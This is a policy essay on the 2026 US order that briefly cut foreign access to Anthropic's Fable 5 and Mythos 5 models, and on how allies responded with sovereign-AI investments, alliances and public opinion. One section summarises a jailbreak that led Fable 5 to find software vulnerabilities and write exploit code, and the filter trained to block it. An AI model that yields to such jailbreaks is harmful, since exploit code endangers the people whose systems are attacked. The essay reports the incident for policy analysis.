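On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two most capable models. This was the first time it had used export controls to withhold AI models from its allies, and the order lasted 18 days. An ally that loses the right to buy American chips still has the ones it already bought, but it loses a frontier model hosted on American servers as soon as the company turns it off.

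### Who could use Mythos in the spring

The dispute over access had begun two months earlier, in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than most human specialists. Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI set up a comparable programme called Daybreak.

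*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American agencies tested Mythos for both cyber defence and digital espionage. In one government test, it found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. At first, only a few allied countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model. EU institutions openly demanded access and were still asking in June. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report by Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), says that no European bank had the model by then either, although security experts thought it could greatly strengthen attacks on banks.

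The delay matters because open-weight models soon catch up in hacking skills. If the lag that UK AISI measured holds for Mythos, an ally that waits half a year for access will get it at about the time criminals can download a model that hacks as well. In the spring, Anthropic was still choosing its own partners, so most allies were waiting on Anthropic as much as on the American government.

### The order of 12 June

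On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for powerful models. Developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The section on this scheme stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

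A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 blocks most requests that could help a hacker and went on sale worldwide. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, alongside the American government and private firms.

The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order could cover people inside the country because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if the giver and recipient are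 both in California. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Britain's testers and American customers alike lost Fable 5 three days after its release.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

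### The flaw behind the order

The letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow because it mostly involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. The company argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a clear and fair procedure.

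Anthropic later tested other models on the same task. Three weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an interest in this result, but the government can easily check it, and Anthropic says the government's testers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were very strong. If the tests are right, the order did little to keep this skill from foreigners, who could have used Kimi K2.7 throughout.

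American officials said little about their reasons for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on 26 June that it had worked with the government "to address risks associated with the Covered Models", according to Fortune (2026). In July Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Neither explains why the order singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts.

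The reason was probably legal, since export controls apply to foreigners and Reiners calls them the only tool the administration had. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) argues that the government needs an option in between.

### How access came back

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale worldwide | Open to a few Glasswing partners |
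| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for more than 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back, with access for more foreign partners still under discussion |

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that American organisations got access first. Their foreign staff could also use Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. For several days, a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model while France's cyber defence agency could not. Washington was now granting access by organisation rather than by nationality, and it did not treat allied governments as trusted organisations.

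To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Allied governments gained nothing directly from these promises, although a safer Fable 5 presumably benefits their citizens too.

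The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anthropic and the administration continued with an earlier plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

### What allies asked for

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, four days after the order. At the opening dinner on 16 June, several delegations discussed with Lutnick a scheme that would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The diplomats who described it to Rose and colleagues said that the partners could be countries or companies, and that they expected no public statement.

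A scheme for countries would have resembled an alliance commitment, because a government could have relied on it for all its hospitals and ministries, whereas a scheme for companies would let Washington choose companies one at a time. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter allowing some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Allied diplomats had hoped the phrase would cover their countries, but these partners were the American organisations.

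On 17 June Trump and other leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead, but nobody made a binding commitment, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). On the same day China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed a global AI organisation open to all countries (Quartz, 2026).

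Amodei wanted the US government to lead a coalition even though it had just shut down Anthropic's best models, and Carney agreed even though Canadians were locked out. Both needed Washington's goodwill to get the models back, and they gave up nothing by agreeing over lunch. Carney's support is therefore weak evidence that Canada was content with American control, but it suggests that the cut-off had not made Canada look for a different leader.

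Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June without even an informal guarantee of access. According to Reiners, an access guarantee had been his first request.

European officials talked a good deal about independence in the same weeks, but in practice the EU was seeking to depend on the United States on better terms. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in June that one aim of its new laws was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. On 1 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that EU legislation was not up for negotiation. He also said that the EU hoped to step up its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime. The Commission's action plan on AI and cybersecurity, published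 that month, aims for structured ways to get secure access to advanced models, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Shortly before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention access to models, although Trump would arrive with unusual leverage over the other members. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that NATO had to adapt, since any capability open to its enemies was also open to allies that moved first. But Estonia could not move first with Mythos unless an American company and the Commerce Department allowed it. NATO has a planning group in which allies can question American nuclear policy, but decisions about who could use Mythos were made outside the alliance.

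The allied demands reported in the press were about access to the models, not bases, troops or treaty promises. The allies were arguing within alliances they still wanted, much as they do over burden sharing.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Reiners wrote in October that American controls on models "have only tightened" since the June talks in Evian. This is wrong for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the United States lifted its controls on them two weeks after the talks. The news report Reiners links to as evidence is from 13 June, before the talks began.

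In a looser sense Reiners may be right, because the government has gained influence over releases without formal controls. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. By mid-July the White House was choosing which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, according to a CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then the developers had decided. A White House official denied that it approved private releases, which may be formally true. But a developer that saw Anthropic's models become unavailable within hours will probably treat a White House request as an order.

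The Commerce Department's latest rule, in force since 19 November, concerns hardware. BIS (2026) says it is meant to close a loophole that lets Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in other countries. Data centres need a licence to use such chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed states, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. None of these five countries is in NATO, and BIS's announcement does not name any AI model.

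The formal barrier that kept allies from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is gone, but the legal power behind it has not changed, and the EU still has no guarantee of access. Outsiders also cannot be certain that no other model is under a similar order. The June directive was a letter to one company rather than a published rule, and its details became public largely because Anthropic described them.

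### Clumsiness or coercion

After the order, Europeans quickly grew more worried about a kill switch, meaning the power to disable another country's systems by cutting off the services or updates they need. Reiners thinks these fears were overblown because the order was a hasty response to a reported flaw and the White House has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies.

The details mostly support this. The order named no country and included no demand that an ally could have met. It hurt an American company and its American customers as much as anyone else, and the government withdrew it once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw. It also damaged the administration's campaign to sell American AI abroad, as Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

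The target may also have been Anthropic itself. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its relations with the government broke down (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A remark made four months later does not prove a motive in June, and the request to OpenAI suggests a more general worry about hacking. If Anthropic was the target, though, allies can lose access to a model because of an American domestic dispute in which they have no say.

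*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) examines the legal powers behind a cut-off and leaves motive aside. The Treasury can use sanctions to forbid American firms to serve a particular person or organisation. The Commerce Department can use export controls to block a technology by country, use or type of user, including by nationality. Companies have to obey, regardless of their contracts. European versions of American cloud services, with local staff and customer-held encryption keys, can slow a cut-off or make it more visible, but cannot prevent it.

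Washington has also used this power against a named target. After it sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Khan reportedly lost access to an email account hosted by Microsoft. The company told the British Parliament that the court had decided to cut off his access, and later corrected its testimony. This case is closer to coercion than the June order, though it involved one official and not an allied country.

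Reiners is mainly judging what Washington intended, while Chavez describes what it can do, so both can be right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ally saw a 20 percent chance that Washington was willing to use model access as a weapon against allies. Suppose also that a government willing to do this had a 10 percent chance of issuing an order like the one in June, which made no demand and cut off American users too, and that an unwilling one had a 20 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, the order should lower the ally's estimate from 20 to about 11 percent. But it should raise the ally's estimate of the chance of losing a model overnight for any reason, because that has just happened.

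A ministry needs a second supplier, or an open-weight model that it can start up at short notice, to guard against an accidental interruption. Protection from deliberate coercion requires AI that works without any American chips, software or updates, which costs far more and which no ally has. The June order is a good argument for having a backup, but a weaker one for doing without American technology.

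The 18-day cut-off is a poor test of how allies would react to a serious loss. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any hospital or army could have come to rely on it, and its users could return to an older model. The dispute also ended before governments could do much more than talk. If an ally lost a model that ran its tax system or air defences for 18 days, the reaction would surely be stronger.

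The next order could also cut off only foreigners. In June Americans lost the models too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. Companies could comply with a narrower order if they adopted controls that check the nationality of AI users, which Greenberg Traurig now advises them to consider. Such an order would weaken Leicht's argument that allies can count on companies to lobby for them, because the companies would lose less if they kept their American customers.

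Trump's remarks fit either reading. Around the time the controls ended, he told Axios, "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," and warned that Europe had to be "very careful" because it was losing its entrepreneurial drive. He was blaming Europe for its weakness rather than threatening it. But an ally that expects the American lead to grow could reasonably conclude that Trump does not feel he owes it access.

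### Promises and rules

Reiners recommends that the United States guarantee allied access to its AI, which would remove the fear of a kill switch. Chavez thinks a complete guarantee is impossible, because no government will give up the power to cut off a dangerous technology in an emergency. Washington could instead bind itself to rules, which would apply only to allies and partners that meet security commitments of their own:

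- It could cut off a partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or stealing model weights.
- It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster procedure for true emergencies.
- It would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service, and would keep essential services such as health care running.
- If it restricted a whole model, it would have to justify the breadth of the order and choose the narrowest form that worked.

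These rules might not have stopped the June order, since officials who feared a wave of cyberattacks could have claimed an emergency. They would have done more to narrow it, because the government would have had to explain why British testers and French banks posed the same risk as unknown users in Russia. A narrower order might have covered only requests about hacking.

Chavez adds that permanent laws give the government the power to cut off allies, while the next president can revoke a promise of restraint made in an executive order. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Chavez therefore wants Congress to write the limits into law eventually, after testing them in export deals. A law is harder to undo, but Congress can also break a promise, as it did with Britain over the atomic partnership.

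The Trump administration has assured the United Arab Emirates of continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials have called this assurance "ironclad". The EU asked for something similar at about the same time and was refused. The UAE is not a democracy and has no treaty like NATO's, but it offered capital and energy for American data centres. This difference in treatment suggests that a partner's contribution to the American AI industry now counts for more than its place in an alliance. However, the assurance covers chips and not models, and Washington has not yet had a strong reason to break it.

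The United States made a firmer commitment with GPS, its satellite navigation system. It used to deliberately degrade the signal for civilian users, but it stopped in 2000 and decided in 2007 to build future satellites without the ability to do this. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a copy of the model on an ally's own computers, which is very unlikely for Mythos because of the risk of theft.

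## What allies have built and signed to reduce dependence

Allied governments have no guarantee of access to American models, so they have been paying for their own chips, data centres and AI companies, signing agreements with one another and, in some cases, moving closer to the United States. Their spending is a better guide than their speeches to what they expect, as long as we separate money they have committed from money they hope others will invest.

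### Targets and commitments in the EU

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package of measures on chips, cloud computing and AI. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind its hospitals and power grids, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). The main sums are €120 billion more for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories (very large AI data centres). Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly targets, and that the Commission wants a little public money to attract a lot of private money. The main public source would be a new fund in the EU budget starting in 2028.

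The EU's planned AI gigafactories are the most concrete part of the effort to reduce dependence. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, which would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres (*EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026)). The €10 billion of public money includes matching funds from member states (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*), and the Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, only about €1 billion is committed and the chips will still be American.

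Even the full €30 billion, about $34 billion over several years, is only about 3 percent of what the world now spends on AI infrastructure in one year. A single gigafactory would have about as many chips as xAI had at one site in 2024, though they would be newer and faster. *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0* (Chandler 2026) reports that the Commission also wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which means growth of 17 to 25 percent a year. If AI capacity also tripled, it would rise from about 2 gigawatts to 6, far below the 55 that *Europe 2031* called for.

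The gigafactories would still be useful as insurance against a sudden cut-off, although Washington could prevent Europe from replacing the chips.

### Canada's stake in Cohere

Canada's national AI strategy, AI for All, published in June 2026, combines wider use of AI with Canadian-controlled infrastructure and support for domestic firms. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, said the country does not want to rely on hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, "south of the border". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, compute that Canada owns is harder for foreigners to restrict, but it will be smaller and probably more expensive than rented American capacity. Canada has committed C$2 billion to computing power, while Meta is putting C$13 billion into one data centre in Alberta.

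The Canadian government's largest single commitment is to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. On 29 October Carney promised to buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion, which Chang's *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (2026) converts to about US$1.14 billion. In return, Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure in the country by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Canada will pay in stages as Cohere reports progress. None of the announced conditions sets a standard for the quality of Cohere's models.

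Cohere is also less Canadian than the announcement suggests. Nvidia and the German retailer Schwarz Group are investing alongside the government in a funding round that could reach $7 billion (Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). In April, Cohere announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer (Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*).

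### Agreements between Canada and Europe

Canada and Germany began cooperating through a Digital Alliance in December 2025 (Government of Canada, *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger*, 2025). In February 2026 they launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to build up their own AI capacity with trusted partners (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, told The Logic that neither Canada nor Europe has the scale to compete alone.

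Norway joined the discussions in March and Finland in April, but both made only loose commitments. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), the ministers promised only to explore cooperation on compute and on frontier models designed for safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, returned to Berlin in early November for more talks.

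The broadest agreement is the Alliance for the Future, which Canada and the EU launched in Montréal on 30 October 2026. In the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), the leaders promised "joint work on digital infrastructure facing unprecedented demand". They said this would cover what AI runs on, "from trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure to data, models, software". These passages include no budget or deadline for a shared model.

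Canada did get something concrete that day by joining the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a network with 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", the data centres that the EU has set up for AI developers. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER in Germany (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). JUPITER ranks among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2026, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*). But it has only about 24,000 Nvidia chips, a quarter as many as one planned gigafactory would have, so it is useful for research but far too small to train a frontier model. Canada is also planning its own public supercomputer for C$890 million, and Solomon is open to linking it to the European network.

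Carney wants to go further and make Canada the EU's first "associate member". Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026) reported that the two sides plan to define an "ever-closer association", short of full membership, by their 2027 summit. They also took the first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable, because about 80 percent of Canada's internet traffic now passes through the United States.

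### Britain, Japan and South Korea

These three allies have put money into their own AI while tying themselves more closely to American suppliers. In 2025 Britain planned to spend up to £2 billion on public compute by 2030 and up to £500 million on a Sovereign AI Unit. That September it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, and OpenAI announced a British branch of its Stargate data-centre project. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI later backed out, citing energy prices and copyright, after the wider deal had stalled.

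In November 2024, Japan announced about ¥10 trillion (then some $65 billion) in support for its chip and AI industries by 2030. Less than a year later, it promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, more than eight times as much, mostly through loans and guarantees, in exchange for lower tariffs.

South Korea set aside about ₩10 trillion, roughly $7 billion, for AI in its 2026 budget and started a contest among Korean companies to build national models. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the government and Korean companies with more than 260,000 chips. SK Telecom, one of the contestants, became part of the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026, when Wired reported that the American order was partly a reaction to the company's access to Mythos. American officials alleged that SK Telecom had ties to China. If Wired is right, the company's access may have contributed to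 every other ally losing its own.

### Trading data centres for access

Compute-for-access deals have so far brought allies data centres but no guaranteed access to models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June that he knew of no deal with such a guarantee. OpenAI partly withdrew from a Stargate site in Norway, which Microsoft is now building out. The United Arab Emirates had to work hard just to get American chips, so it could not ask for much more.

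He expects later deals to include access, because companies are short of capacity for running their models and may want less of it concentrated in one country, where local opposition or a political dispute could stop them. But they will build abroad only if it is fast, so a country that takes four years to build a data centre has little to offer. OpenAI's retreats in Britain and Norway also show that an ally needs a binding contract with the company as much as it needs the US government's goodwill.

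### Import, specialise or build

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They published it in February, four months before the cut-off. Ball has advised the White House on AI, and Leicht has co-written a plan for exporting American AI to allies, so their advice also suits American sellers. Allies need not reject it for that reason, but they should want to know what happens if the supply of American AI stops.

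In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three dangers for allies that depend on foreign AI. First, a supplier may raise its prices, so an ally needs to be able to switch to another. Second, a supplier may ration access when chips are scarce. An ally can't stockpile AI services as it can oil, so it needs several suppliers in different places and some compute of its own. Third, a supplier may cut the ally off completely. Leicht thinks no country can afford full protection against that, but an ally can run its most sensitive services on secure domestic systems and share a weaker fallback model, perhaps from the French company Mistral, with its neighbours.

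On this view, the gigafactories are a sensible response to rationing and Cohere is a possible fallback. Leicht worries that governments will mistake companies like Cohere for a route to the frontier. A minister who has invested in a national champion will be slow to admit that it has fallen behind, and may force hospitals and ministries to use its products. He complains that French officials start meetings struggling with the state's own video software, then give up and phone each other.

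Specialising in industrial AI is a different way for allies to protect themselves. Even if an AI model designs a drug or a robot, somebody has to test or build it, and Leicht thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at such work. If American AI companies came to depend on those factories and laboratories, allies would still have something to withhold after the United States had pulled ahead. Unlike faster adoption of American models, control of a scarce factory might increase the share of later gains that an ally can enforce, until AI-run factories elsewhere replaced it.

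### A shared frontier model

Leicht accepts that importing AI is a gamble if the best models matter as much as he fears and the United States is as unreliable as some allies fear. In that case, only a frontier model of their own would make middle powers secure. He estimates that building one would take about $500 billion over four years and roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The seven EU gigafactories together would supply less than a quarter of that number, if the chips were comparable.

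His ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Each would pay its full share on the first day, with no refunds, so that none could be bought off later. The money would go to a company run like an American AI laboratory. Each government would appoint one technically competent official to deal with the company and otherwise leave it alone.

The members could afford it. Their combined output is roughly $35 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year is under 0.4 percent of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that losing access to frontier AI would cost them 5 percent of output for ten years, or $17.5 trillion. The project would then be worth its price if there were more than about a 3 percent chance both that the cut-off would happen and that the shared model would work. If the chance of a cut-off were 10 percent, the shared model would need about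 a 30 percent chance of working. This estimate leaves out American retaliation, which could raise the threshold a good deal.

Leicht nevertheless expects that it will not happen, and his reasons are mostly political:

- Treasuries would have to pay for a speculative project with no clear customers. Private investors carry that risk in the United States, but Leicht thinks no comparable private capital exists elsewhere.
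- If Britain, Japan and South Korea stayed out to protect their own deals with Washington, the project would start with Canada, as much of Europe as possible, and perhaps Australia and New Zealand. The EU also has a poor record of building what it announces.
- The project would need American chips. Nvidia would like another big customer, but Washington can refuse Europe more safely than it can refuse China, because Europe would not build its own chips in response.
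- Engineers now rely on American AI agents to write code. Without them the project would start slowly and fall further behind.
- The retaliation he expects from the United States could extend to its help for Ukraine.

Leicht estimated in June that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost, so by his estimate it is now about $600 billion.

He proposes that the coalition solve the chip problem by trading Dutch machines and Asian memory for a share of the chips they help to make. That would require a joint threat from the suppliers, and each has reason to settle before the others. He also thinks American officials might not take the project seriously enough to stop it until it was well under way. He may be right, but it would be hard to raise $500 billion without attracting attention.

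A cheaper version would follow a few months behind the leaders and publish its models openly. Leicht objects that allies are worried about what the leader does during those months, and this would not solve that problem. Washington would also dislike it, since it would undercut American companies and make dangerous capabilities available to everyone. Leicht's objection is strongest if a short lead helps the leader pull further ahead. If it doesn't, a model four months behind might be good enough for nearly everything.

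### Which way each step points

| Date | Step | Money or machines | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | British, Japanese and South Korean technology deals with the United States | Chips and data centres, without guaranteed access to models | Closer alignment |
| December 2025–April 2026 | Canada's agreements with Germany, Norway and Finland | Mostly plans to explore joint work | Pooling, mainly on paper |
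| 3 June 2026 | EU technology sovereignty package | Targets of up to €200 billion per area | Hedging |
| Late June 2026 | EU joins Pax Silica | None | Closer alignment |
| 30 July 2026 | Bids open for EU gigafactories | At least 700,000 chips; €10 billion of public money planned | Hedging |
| 29 October 2026 | Canada's stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Hedging |
| 30 October 2026 | Alliance for the Future; Canada joins the supercomputer network | Time on JUPITER | Pooling |

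None of these steps counts as balancing, because none is an attempt to build strength against the United States. The EU joined an American-led supply-chain group within weeks of announcing that it wanted to depend less on foreign technology. South Korea's Nvidia chips are hard to classify, because they reduce the country's dependence on American cloud companies but increase its dependence on an American chip designer. Most of the money has gone into hedging, while pooling has so far produced mainly agreements rather than computing hardware.

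### How much of this is due to AI

Allies had many other reasons to distance themselves from Washington, including tariffs, the threat to annex Greenland, the Iran war and doubts about the nuclear umbrella. They had begun to do so before the June cut-off. Canada and Germany agreed to work together on AI in December 2025. Canada and the EU were discussing AI data centres that same month, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). In January 2026, during the Greenland dispute, Carney spoke at Davos about avoiding a choice "between hegemons and hyperscalers". The EU first asked companies about gigafactories in 2025 and, after several postponements, published its package nine days before the cut-off.

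The October agreements followed the cut-off, which may have encouraged them. The Council on Foreign Relations names both the trade war with the United States and the "Mythos kill-switch" as influences on Canada's approach. We cannot tell how much each contributed, and Canada was already working on sovereign compute before Mythos or the cut-off.

The leaders' reasons were also broader than AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists seven things that a sovereign country now needs secure access to, including minerals, vaccines and payment systems, with AI last. The joint statement cites geopolitical tensions, economic fragmentation, climate change and technological change. The leaders also regretted American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing ‘associate’ EU membership* (2026)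 reports that they blamed a destabilised international order. They worried that a supplier might use its position against them, not that one state would gain a decisive advantage.

Differences between allies support the same conclusion. The June order shut out British, Japanese and Canadian users, yet Canada has turned towards Europe far more than Britain or Japan has turned away from Washington. Canada was in a trade war, and Trump had called for it to become the 51st state. The comparison is rough because Japan also faced tariffs and, unlike Canada, has China and North Korea nearby.

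The budgets are also small. Canada's stake in Cohere, for example, is worth about 0.05 percent of the country's yearly output. A government that expected a decisive American lead, and thought it could do something about it, would surely spend more. Some governments may expect the lead but think competing is hopeless, in which case it would make sense to spend little and seek better relations with Washington. But the simpler explanation is that they see AI as important infrastructure. That is probably why they are buying chips and models, and their quarrels with Washington explain much of why they want to own them.

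### Whether defence commitments changed

None of these agreements releases an ally from a defence treaty with the United States. In Montréal, Canada and the EU promised to speed up their existing defence partnership in areas such as the arms industry, maritime security and hybrid threats. The EU welcomed Canada's interest in playing a larger part in its military and civilian missions. The leaders presented the new alliance as a complement to their other partnerships.

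The larger changes of 2026, such as the smaller American role in Europe and France's new nuclear policy, had other causes. Canada, the ally that has moved furthest towards Europe on AI, still leads NATO's brigade in Latvia.

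## What surveys and survey experiments show about public support

Allied governments have kept their defence treaties with the United States while paying for some AI of their own, and many of their voters seem to want both. American opinion may matter even more, because a president with a decisive AI lead would be less free to abandon allies if American voters object to broken promises.

### Alliances under an unpopular president

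In August 2025 three research institutes surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, 1,585 in South Korea and 1,037 in Japan, using coordinated questions. *Public Opinion and the Future of US-Korea-Japan Trilateral Cooperation* (Korea Economic Institute, 2026) reports that 73 percent of South Korean respondents disliked President Trump, yet 73 percent viewed the United States favourably. In Japan, 70 percent disliked Trump, while 86 percent called the relationship with the United States important. The Korea Economic Institute, a Washington think tank registered as an agent of a South Korean public body, concludes that both publics separate the president from the alliance.

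This is less convincing for Japan, because people can resent a relationship they consider important. Only about 40 percent of Japanese respondents viewed the United States favourably, and 41 percent of those with an unfavourable view gave the president as a reason. Nearly half doubted that American nuclear protection was sufficient, 45 percent expected relations to worsen, and 17 percent named the United States as a security threat.

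The Japanese answers on trade are also relevant to chip controls. Although 69 percent saw China as a threat, 50 percent opposed American rules on trade and investment with China and only 27 percent supported them. A Japanese government that copied American export controls would therefore be going further than its voters supported. The survey took place ten months before the United States cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, so opinion may have changed since.

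### Fear of too little protection and of too much

Sukin and Seo (2024), in *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma*, measured fears of abandonment and entrapment separately. In June 2023 they surveyed 1,029 people in Australia, 1,242 in Indonesia, 1,199 in Japan, 1,003 in South Korea and 810 in Taiwan. They asked how likely the United States was to retaliate with nuclear weapons if China or North Korea launched a nuclear attack on the respondent's country, and whether the respondent would approve. People who do not expect American retaliation have reason to fear abandonment, while those who expect it and disapprove are closer to fearing entrapment.

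In every country surveyed except Japan, most respondents expected retaliation. In Australia, 61 percent were confident of it, but only 49 percent would want it. Respondents in South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia were also more likely to expect retaliation than to want it, while Japanese respondents were more likely to approve of it than to expect it. Approval ranged from 42 percent in Taiwan to 60 percent in Japan for a North Korean attack.

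A large American AI lead could ease allies' fear of abandonment but increase their fear of entrapment. If the United States could strike China at little risk to itself, Japanese voters might have more trust in its promise to defend them, while Australians might worry that it would escalate too readily. Neither reaction would weaken an alliance by itself, but voters who fear entrapment may resist hosting American data centres or weapons.

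Sukin and Seo also found that 69 percent of South Koreans, 62 percent of Indonesians and 60 percent of Taiwanese would support a nuclear weapons programme of their own. Indonesia has no American security guarantee and no nuclear-armed enemy on its border, so doubts about the United States cannot fully explain this support.

### European trust in 2026

European trust in the United States had fallen before the dispute over Anthropic's models. In a poll in 15 countries, only one in ten Europeans saw the United States as an ally, and most doubted it would help if their country were attacked (Henley, 2026, *Only one in 10 Europeans now see US as an ally*). The article appeared on 10 June, two days before the order that cut off access to the models. In July, Euronews' *Confidence in Trump and the US's reliability declines across Europe* (2026) reported a similar decline.

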